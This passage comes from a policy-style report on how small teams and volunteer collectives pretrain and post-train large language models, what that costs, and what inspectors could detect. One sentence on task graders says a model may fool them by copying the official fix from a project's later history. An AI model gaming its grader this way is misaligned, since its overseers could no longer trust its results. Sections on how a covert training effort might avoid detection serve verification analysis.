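All three pretraining runs used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold Anthropic recommends for regulating large developers. The two smaller labs report much higher costs than DeepSeek mainly because they counted more of the work. By the estimates above, chip time for the final run alone would have cost about $8 million for Trinity Large and $6.5 million for Ripple, only moderately more than for V3.

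### How they compared with the best closed models

Arcee used most of its cluster time for pretraining, so the January 2026 preview of Trinity Large had only light post-training. The preview scored 24% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had scored far higher on an earlier edition a year before. Arcee then added much more reinforcement learning and released Trinity-Large-Thinking later in 2026, which scored 96%.

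VentureBeat compares that version with Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest closed models. On PinchBench, a test of agent tasks, Trinity scored 91.9 and Opus 93.3. On SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software bugs, Trinity scored 63.2 and Opus 75.6. The scores come from a chart that Arcee supplied, and labs tend to choose tests that suit their models, so the 12-point gap in programming is probably the better measure of how far Trinity trails Opus.

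A small lab's target can also become outdated before the lab releases its model. Arcee picked its target, the base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5, about six months before it could release anything. Trinity's base model roughly matched it, but by then Z.ai had improved GLM twice through further post-training. Every developer has this problem, but a large one can start its next model before finishing the current one.

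Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests how well an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. No other American open-weight model scored higher, though Reflection AI's much larger Beam was close at 80.1. Ricursive published no comparison with closed or Chinese models. It had increased the share of code in Ripple's training data, so coding tests favor the model. Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) notes that Ripple trails Inkling 2 Small, another new Western open model, on other benchmarks.

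Inkling 2 Small, from the much better-known startup Thinking Machines Lab, has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Ripple falls short of that model outside coding, so it was probably well behind the closed frontier in general ability. It may have been much closer in the narrower skill that Ricursive cared about.

### Bigger ambitions, bigger labs

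The Chinese labs that Arcee was trying to catch are far larger. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their staff numbers when they prepared to list in Hong Kong. MiniMax had about 385 employees in September 2025, and Z.ai had about 880 that June. Close to three quarters of the staff at each company worked in research and development. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had around 300 people at the start of 2026, according to press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai were well past the limit of 200 technical staff for a small private team, and Moonshot was near or above it.

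Many of these people build products and serve customers, as they do at the American labs. But post-training also needs more staff. Atkins thought MiniMax's and Z.ai's models were more useful than their benchmark scores suggested because both labs had invested in long reinforcement learning. He said Arcee's system still needed a lot of work, and the next step was to go from about ten training environments to a hundred. This work grows with the range of tasks the model should handle.

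A lab can also choose to stay small and spend its money on computing. Recursive, a different startup from Ricursive, had about 25 employees when it signed a multi-year computing contract with Amazon for about $410 million, or $16 million per employee, according to The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill*. Its first model, Flint, is much smaller than Trinity or Ripple, with 40 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that a small team of people and AI agents built it from scratch in under four months and that it leads models of similar size and design on coding tests. Recursive designed Flint to run on a laptop, so it is not yet evidence that 25 people can build a frontier model.

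### The labs that nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample, because they include only labs that had something to announce. A startup whose training run fails has little reason to publish a report and may go back to adapting other people's models. Nobody knows how many small teams have tried to train a large model and given up, so we can't estimate the next team's chance of success from these cases.

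Arcee nearly failed. If the six changes hadn't worked, it would have used up most of its money and cluster time, and outsiders might have learned only that a small company had changed its plans. Ricursive, by contrast, had raised $335 million, according to DAC's *Ricursive*. A budget of $32 million was less than a tenth of that, so the company could have afforded to fail and start again.

Ricursive's staff also had experience that its budget doesn't reflect. They came from companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia, and had worked on Gemini, Claude and Google's AI chips. People with that background have already seen large runs go wrong while another company was paying for them. Their background also helps them raise money. Ricursive's founders had created AlphaChip, a Google system for laying out chips, and the company announced a $300 million funding round less than two months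 after its public launch, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it on the round. Recursive's founder, Richard Socher, had been chief scientist at Salesforce (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and investors put $650 million into Recursive.

Arcee is the best counterexample. McQuade had worked on the business side of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Arcee had never pretrained a model at this scale. It did have two years of post-training work, practice on three smaller models, and partners who knew the parts of the job it didn't. This suggests that a capable team can learn large-scale pretraining in about six months without a core of people from the biggest labs. A team without outside partners would probably need more time or more people.

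## What have volunteer and open-source collectives managed to train?

Arcee and Ricursive had investors to cover the cost of their mistakes. Volunteers, universities and nonprofit institutes have also trained large models, mostly on donated or borrowed chips. One group did it with a smaller staff than either startup. These groups publish their code, logs and plans, so outsiders can see in some detail who did the work and what went wrong.

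### Volunteers and a public supercomputer

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe the largest model they built. The paper has 17 authors, three of them leads. The cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 A100s, and the model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in all:

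6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

At the speed the team reports, that is about two months of work. No larger dense model was available for download at the time, but companies already had dense models with more than 500 billion parameters. EleutherAI couldn't afford to search for good training settings, so it used values between those OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3. The team also found a coding mistake too late to restart training, though later tests on small models suggested it did no harm.

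BigScience, a research workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated, trained a much larger model, BLOOM, that same year. It had 176 billion parameters and trained for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government pays for, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Training on about 366 billion tokens took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B. BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier. Hundreds of researchers took part, but many of them assembled the multilingual dataset or designed other parts of the project, so the headcount doesn't show how many people the run itself needed.

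### Ai2 and its paid staff

Most of the open projects that followed employ their core staff. The best known is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Ai2 had roughly 200 people in March 2026, according to GeekWire, and they work on much more than language models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens using up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It lists core contributors separately from the other authors and credits four people with setting up and supporting the cluster.

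The largest model in the next version also had 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls it the strongest "fully open" thinking model, meaning that Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the parameters. Few models are fully open, though. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo and has since left Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were obviously far from the frontier in performance, even compared with others of their size.

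Ai2 has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo. Ai2's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation that funds individual proposals instead of an annual budget, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*. Ai2 has continued its work, and in October 2026 it released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

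### Marin, from one full-time person to ten

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024, with chips from Google's research program. Its first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 16 of 19 tests. The project still had only one full-time person when it produced its next model, with 32 billion parameters.

*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the second run, which trained the 32-billion-parameter model, took ten times as much compute as Snowball, a later Marin model. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) puts Snowball at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the second run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴, nearly as much as Arcee's Trinity Large. The ratio of compute to people is remarkable, even allowing for the students and other part-time contributors left out of a count of full-time staff.

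In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, the project's founder, Hall (2026), recalls starting the run on chips that Google could take back at short notice. The loss began to spike, and the team had to change the architecture partway through and move to a more stable cluster. Hall concluded that a run of that size needed more than one person to look after it, and that the project had more or less reached the limit of what one person could do with borrowed infrastructure.

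In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that now employs all its full-time engineers, and the staff grew to ten. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori then paid for a much bigger run on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The new model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains, and it trained on 18 trillion tokens:

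6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining ended on November 5, 2026, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. At $5 per chip-hour, the price assumed above for Arcee's chips, the roughly 80 days of training would have cost about $7 million.

The team of ten did only about twice as much computation as one person had, but its training went far more smoothly. Dial, who led the model's design, says two earlier mixture-of-experts runs of about 10²³ FLOP each finished within 1% of the loss the team had predicted. The team then used the new chips heavily for a month before the launch to look for faults it hadn't thought of. One was a numerical error that occurred about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten. Arcee, by comparison, lost ten days to collapsing runs.

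Hall missed most of the preparation, first on vacation and then ill with a tropical fever. In those weeks, the other staff moved the whole training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's and launched on time. During the run, the software recovered from hardware failures automatically, and the engineers never set up on-call pagers.

The finished base model took a quarter less compute than DeepSeek's V3, but it should be stronger than V3 because methods improved over the two years between them. Marin's results after post-training are less impressive so far. Feuer estimates that Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The best closed models are further ahead.

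### How training over the internet works

All of these groups needed someone to give them a cluster. Other developers have tried to do without one by linking chips in many places over the internet.

The obstacle is communication speed. Inside a data center, chips share their proposed parameter changes after every step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. A home connection uploads at about 60 megabits a second, which would stretch the training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 to 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

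The usual solution is a method called DiLoCo. Each group of chips keeps a full copy of the model and trains alone for many steps. It then works out how far its copy has moved, and the groups average their movements:

update from one group = shared parameters − that group's parameters after its solo steps

new shared parameters = old shared parameters − step size × average of all updates

Then every group starts again from the new shared parameters. Covenant AI, a company that trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, had its groups compress their updates and exchange them every 30 steps. A group sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update, rounded to 2 bits each. It keeps the remainder and adds most of it to its next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that compression shrinks the updates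 more than 146-fold. Together with the 30-step interval, this cuts traffic more than 4,000-fold.

While the groups train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, so averaging them produces a worse model than training one on all the data. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern held, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a single cluster to perform equally well.

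DiLoCo also requires each group to have enough memory for the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) splits the model instead. Each machine holds a few layers, compresses its results about a hundredfold and sends them to a machine holding the next layers, so ordinary gaming cards can take part. Over 40 days, machines from 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. It used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the compute used to train GPT-NeoX-20B four years earlier.

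### The largest run so far

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, used more compute than any other model trained by a volunteer or open-source collective. It trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper has nine authors, and at least 70 participants supplied chips at some point. No more than 20 participants could contribute to a round, and the average was 17. Each had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, so the network typically had around 140 to 160 chips, less than a tenth of the number in Arcee's cluster.

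The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. This figure leaves out the loss from drift. Going by Epoch AI's pattern, 17 groups would waste about 40% of their compute, but Covenant AI used a newer method that had done better than DiLoCo in earlier tests. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while K2, a model of similar size trained in one cluster with slightly more compute, scored 65.5%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only rough evidence, but it suggests that the loss from drift was moderate.

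Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6% on the same exam, which puts Covenant-72B almost three years behind the leading labs. *ImportAI 449* (2026) similarly describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* gives the record to a different model, Orion, which has 100 billion parameters. Orion was trained on 48 A100s in five American data centers, at about 65% of the speed of a single cluster. Even at their full rated speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to match Covenant-72B's compute, so Orion almost certainly used less compute. 0G advertises a system for 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a training framework, not a finished model.

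Two earlier projects show that completing a run does not guarantee a useful model. Prime Intellect, a startup that links chips from different owners, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with up to 14 approved groups of eight H100s. The model had 10 billion parameters, took 6 × 10²² FLOP and scored 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Nous Research, another startup, began training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and scored 24.2% on MMLU.

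Prime Intellect then turned to reinforcement learning, which is better suited to training over the internet because machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Its INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines to improve an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. For INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training project, the company returned to a centralized cluster.

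### What held these groups back

| Model | People | Who supplied the chips | Parameters | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 17 authors, 3 of them leads | CoreWeave | 20 billion | 5.7 × 10²² |
| BLOOM (2022) | Hundreds of researchers | French government | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 12 authors | Approved contributors | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
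| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Part of Ai2's staff | Google Cloud | 32 billion | Up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 9 authors | At least 70 participants | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 12 authors | 330 contributors' machines | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 10 full-time staff | Huang Foundation | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

People were not the main limit on pretraining. Every model in the table except BLOOM and Olmo came from a core team of about 20 or fewer. Data was not scarce either. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin drew on 152 open datasets, with most of the text coming from a handful of open-source labs. According to Hall, Held personally found most of the data for the big run.

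Compute was a much tighter limit. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 40 times as much compute as Marin's largest run and about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B. Volunteers are unlikely to close that gap. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulated proteins on people's home computers. Epoch AI calculates that at its peak it could have supplied 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Paying participants, as Covenant AI did through a cryptocurrency network, might attract more chips. The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that it will reach frontier scale this decade.

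Payment also brings difficulties. Macrocosmos, a rival, argues in *Orion-100B* that almost no one could join Covenant-72B because participants needed equipment costing about $50 an hour. The network behind Covenant-72B went through a governance crisis within weeks of the model's release, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Technical coordination has proved easier. Covenant AI's software ran quick checks on every participant, tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model, and replaced participants who dropped out.

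For a group that has a good base model, post-training is now the harder part. It needs automatically graded tasks, and few of these are public. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) uses the example of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks. Its creators started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and got 2,294 usable tasks. OpenAI then paid 93 developers to check 1,699 of those, and they flagged more than two thirds. About a sixth of the 500 tasks in the final set later turned out to be broken too.

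Companies get around the shortage by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams, Feuer notes. Lambert (2026) writes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of progress at the frontier in 18 months. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that full post-training is moving out of reach for groups with few resources, as pretraining seemed to be in early 2023. Marin's record fits this. It predicted its pretraining losses to within 1%, but Snowball took more than 100 post-trained versions and was still about a year behind.

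### Public projects and secret ones

Few of these groups were made up mainly of volunteers. EleutherAI was a volunteer group in 2022, and many BigScience researchers gave their time. Ai2 and Marin have salaried staff, while Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis are companies. Unpaid contributors now mostly lend hardware or work on one part of a project. Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena.

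Still, members of a loose group can clearly learn to train large models, and they take that skill to later projects. Quentin Anthony was an author of both GPT-NeoX-20B and Covenant-72B. Sami Jaghouar and Lucas Atkins worked on INTELLECT-1 before Trinity Large. A covert effort could hire people with this background and download the code, data and training logs that the open projects have published.

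A secret project would have more trouble getting chips the way these collectives do. Foundations and governments want to know what they are paying for, and Open Athena publicly named the foundation behind Marin's largest run. Marin also posts its predictions in advance and streams its results live, which helps attract money and contributors. A training run that anyone can join over the internet has to advertise to strangers, who could include an inspector. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's participants from a public blockchain.

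A rich organization that spreads training across its own sites doesn't need donors or volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this case separately from community projects and points out that a single large data center is easy to detect. Scattered chips may be harder to find, but the open projects don't show how well such an organization could hide its training, because none of them tried to hide theirs.

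## How much human data work does a frontier model need?

Marin's ten staff found enough public text to pretrain a large model, but the project was about a year behind in post-training, partly because post-training needs a different kind of data work. A few people with good software can filter web text for pretraining. Supplying example answers and automatically graded tasks for post-training has become an industry with billions of dollars in revenue, so a covert effort would have to buy this data, produce it itself or find a substitute.

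### Filtering web text

Software reads nearly all the text. Typically, engineers have a strong language model grade a sample of pages for quality, train a much smaller model to imitate the grades, and run the smaller model on the whole collection. People choose the criteria and check the results.

One researcher found most of the data for Marin's largest run. Arcee's credits list 30 people from DatologyAI. DeepSeek's credits for V3 list 31 people in data annotation, though some of them probably worked on post-training.

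Engineers and researchers do this work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Thirty people at those rates would cost between $3 million and $10.5 million a year. A team that starts from open datasets, which others have already filtered, could manage with far fewer people.

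### Writing and ranking answers

In 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used it to score new answers during reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

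Since then, models have become good enough that most people can't improve on their answers, so labs find lawyers, doctors and scientists through specialized vendors. The research firm Sacra estimates that one vendor, Surge AI, reached $1.2 billion in annualized revenue in 2024, mostly from about a dozen labs. Surge had 130 employees and about 50,000 contractors. That comes to $24,000 in revenue per contractor, so most of them must work part-time. Scale AI, an older rival, has about 300,000 contractors, according to Sacra.

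Vendors' revenue has grown very fast since then. At Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, annualized revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion within a year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor, another vendor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of this came from companies that build general-purpose models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

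In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), counts more than five million experts in the company's network. The payments suggest that far fewer are working at any one time. At the average pay Sacra reports, more than $85 an hour, payments of about $410 million (two thirds of $614 million) would cover at most 4.8 million hours of work in six months, or about 4,800 people working full time. This work is spread across all of Mercor's customers.

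Some data workers earn less than $85 an hour. *Surge Ai*, a page on a news-tracking site, summarizes a March 2026 investigation of Mercor and its industry that found pay of $16 to $45 an hour. In China, platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for a task that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). If Mercor's average pay were really $30 an hour, its payments would cover almost 14,000 full-time workers.

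A small team can afford this part of the work. Forty experts working full time for six months at $85 an hour would cost $3.4 million before the vendor's margin. Software also now does much of the grading. An expert can write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and a strong model can apply it to thousands of answers.

### Building tasks that software can check

In the newest kind of data work, people build environments and tasks instead of writing answers. An environment is the software in which a model acts, and each task consists of an instruction and a grader. For example, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with an instruction to summarize revenue by region and a grader that compares the model's summary with a correct one. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment startups about this market, which is mostly hidden from outsiders.

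Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. According to SemiAnalysis, copies of websites for models to practise on cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. SemiAnalysis also counts more than 35 companies selling environments. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging app Slack can cost around $300,000. Arcee wanted to go from about ten training environments to a hundred. At these prices, a hundred copies would cost between $2 million and $30 million, excluding tasks.

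Nobody has published a count of the people who do this work, but task prices allow a rough estimate. At $85 an hour, a $200 task pays for a little over two hours of work and a $2,000 task for about 24. Ten thousand tasks would then take between 12 and 120 people working full time for a year. This estimate is probably too high, since the prices also include the vendor's margin.

Difficulty matters as much as quantity. Because DeepSeek's method for R1 scores each attempt against the rest of its group, the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of seeing at least one success is:

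1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% with 16 attempts

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73% with 64 attempts

A lab that can't afford many attempts therefore needs tasks close to its own model's ability. Tasks that vendors built for Claude or GPT may be too hard to help a weaker model much.

The grader also has to be hard to fool. In a programming task, for example, the model may find the official fix in the project's later history and copy it. Builders test and revise each task many times to close such loopholes. Several interviewees said managing this work was the main bottleneck. One founder said finding experts wasn't that hard, but supervising them and checking their work was. A neolab researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the job.

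Computing costs give buyers a reason to pay for quality. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what a lab spends on running one task, assuming 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts and five uses of the task:

0.5 million × $15 per million × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits if customers think cheap ones waste money. The assumption of 64 attempts is also high. With 16, the number DeepSeek used for R1, the cost would be $600, still more than the cheapest tasks cost.

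Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. That sum would have bought between 500,000 and 5 million individual tasks if all of it had been spent on them. The sum is still small compared with the cost of computing. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was around $19 billion.

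### Making the data instead of buying it

Ricursive Intelligence bought no post-training data for its Ripple model. The company reports that its staff built software to generate examples, filter them and measure which skills the examples covered. They did the same for the training environments, matching tasks to the model's ability and adding harder ones as it improved.

Ripple's reinforcement learning took 1.4 million attempts, about a seventieth of Ricursive's estimate for Reflection AI's Beam, which scored slightly lower on the same coding test. At 16 to 64 attempts per task, that would cover 22,000 to 88,000 tasks, counting repeats. Buying even 22,000 different tasks from vendors would cost between $4.4 million and $44 million, while Ripple's whole programme cost $32 million. Making its own tasks was probably one of Ricursive's biggest savings.

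Coding suits this approach unusually well because a program can run the model's answer and test it. Legal advice and medical opinions can't be tested as easily, and Ripple trailed another new open model outside coding. Ricursive has not named the models that generated its synthetic data. If other developers' models wrote some of it, Ripple also benefited indirectly from the human work behind those models.

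### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is an explicit form of that borrowing. After training R1, DeepSeek used it to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on them. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
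|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but scored 12 points lower on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Scores on the harder mathematics test also fell quickly below that size.

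The data for this was cheap. At about 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens. Human experts could not write that much for anywhere near that price.

Epoch AI also estimates how much pretraining compute distillation can replace. The reduction was several-fold for GPQA but a factor of hundreds or more for MATH, which suggests that a single test is a poor guide. For broader ability, Epoch AI guesses that the reduction is several-fold but less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Ai2 also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction there.

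A fourfold reduction in compute would cut a 10²⁶ FLOP run to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still ten times as much as Marin's largest run. So distillation makes a large difference to a small team's budget, but the team still needs a large cluster unless it only wants a narrow skill such as mathematics.

Distillation has other limits. Developers tend to distill for particular tests, and the resulting models often do worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Distillation also requires access to a teacher model, and the leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. A model that has to act over many steps also needs practice and feedback on its own mistakes. Epoch AI expects labs with little compute to need their own environments and reinforcement learning even if they distill heavily.

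### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

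The labs mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against rubrics, the job that people did for InstructGPT. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 per exchange. That is 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to distill R1 into the Qwen models. Nathan Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

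Later campaigns were larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges, or about 19 a second, to Alibaba from May through July 2026. DeepSeek's total for 14 days in July was 12.1 million, 80 times the figure from February.

That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure leaves out the distilled data. But most of the American models it lists as sources for R1 and V3, including GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. They can't have contributed to the original versions, though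 DeepSeek may have used them for later updates.

Including the price of the data would not change DeepSeek's figure much. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges from February would have cost $22,500. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek gained the research that OpenAI and Anthropic had paid for.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Analysts Osmonbekov interviewed gave another reason for the small gap between the countries' models: a chip shortage had pushed Chinese labs to find more efficient ways to compute attention. Both explanations can be true. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't inspect the request data behind its claims. Its account is detailed enough to show that heavy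 querying took place, but it doesn't show how much the querying improved the models.

Spending records support this only weakly. A lab that learns from a rival's model should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 9.6% for OpenAI, which fits. But the share was only 12.3% for Z.ai, which the US agencies also accuse, and MiniMax's falls to about the same level when its video models are excluded.

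### What inspectors could learn from the data work

A team that hires a large contractor workforce takes a risk, because many people see the tasks and some of them talk. Journalists have interviewed contractors about their pay, and workers in California have sued over their employment status. Vendors also keep invoices and client records, which aren't always secure. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack involving the company in March 2026. Labs know that their orders can reveal what they are training. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it.

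Even fairly small contracts have become public. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) cites a New York Post report that four major data vendors to American labs and the Pentagon were also quietly working for Chinese labs. One vendor got only about 2% of its quarterly revenue from China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. But these customers were well known, and an unknown one might attract less attention.

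Inspectors could ask the vendors to report unusual orders. In 2026 this would have been fairly simple, since a few large vendors sold mostly to a few dozen developers. It may get harder as more kinds of companies buy data. Mercor, one of the vendors, expects to earn more from startups and large ordinary companies than from the big model developers by 2028. Many of these customers will buy expert data to adapt open-weight models to their own business, and their orders could look much like those of a team training a frontier model.

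A company can see heavy use of its commercial model. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected DeepSeek's campaign even though it involved only 150,000 exchanges, fewer than a fifth of the number of examples used to distill R1. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many smaller campaigns it missed. Detection also didn't stop the practice, which grew roughly tenfold by the summer. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's later safeguards cut the data that distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Under an agreement that restricted training, a provider's alert could help inspectors even if the provider had already blocked the accounts.

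If the teacher is an open-weight model running on a team's own chips, no provider sees the queries. Downloading public datasets also reveals little, because students, companies and hobbyists all do it. Inspectors might find almost no evidence in the data work of a covert team that relied on both. But the team's teacher would be weaker than the best closed models, and the team would still have to build its own tasks for reinforcement learning.

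## Can rented clouds and managed platforms replace an infrastructure team?

Even with free data and an open-weight teacher, a team has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Large labs employ infrastructure engineers to do that. A small team can now rent or download most of what those engineers provide, but it still needs a few people who can set the system up and trace unusual faults. When a team rents, the provider also learns who it is and how many chips it uses.

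### What infrastructure engineers do

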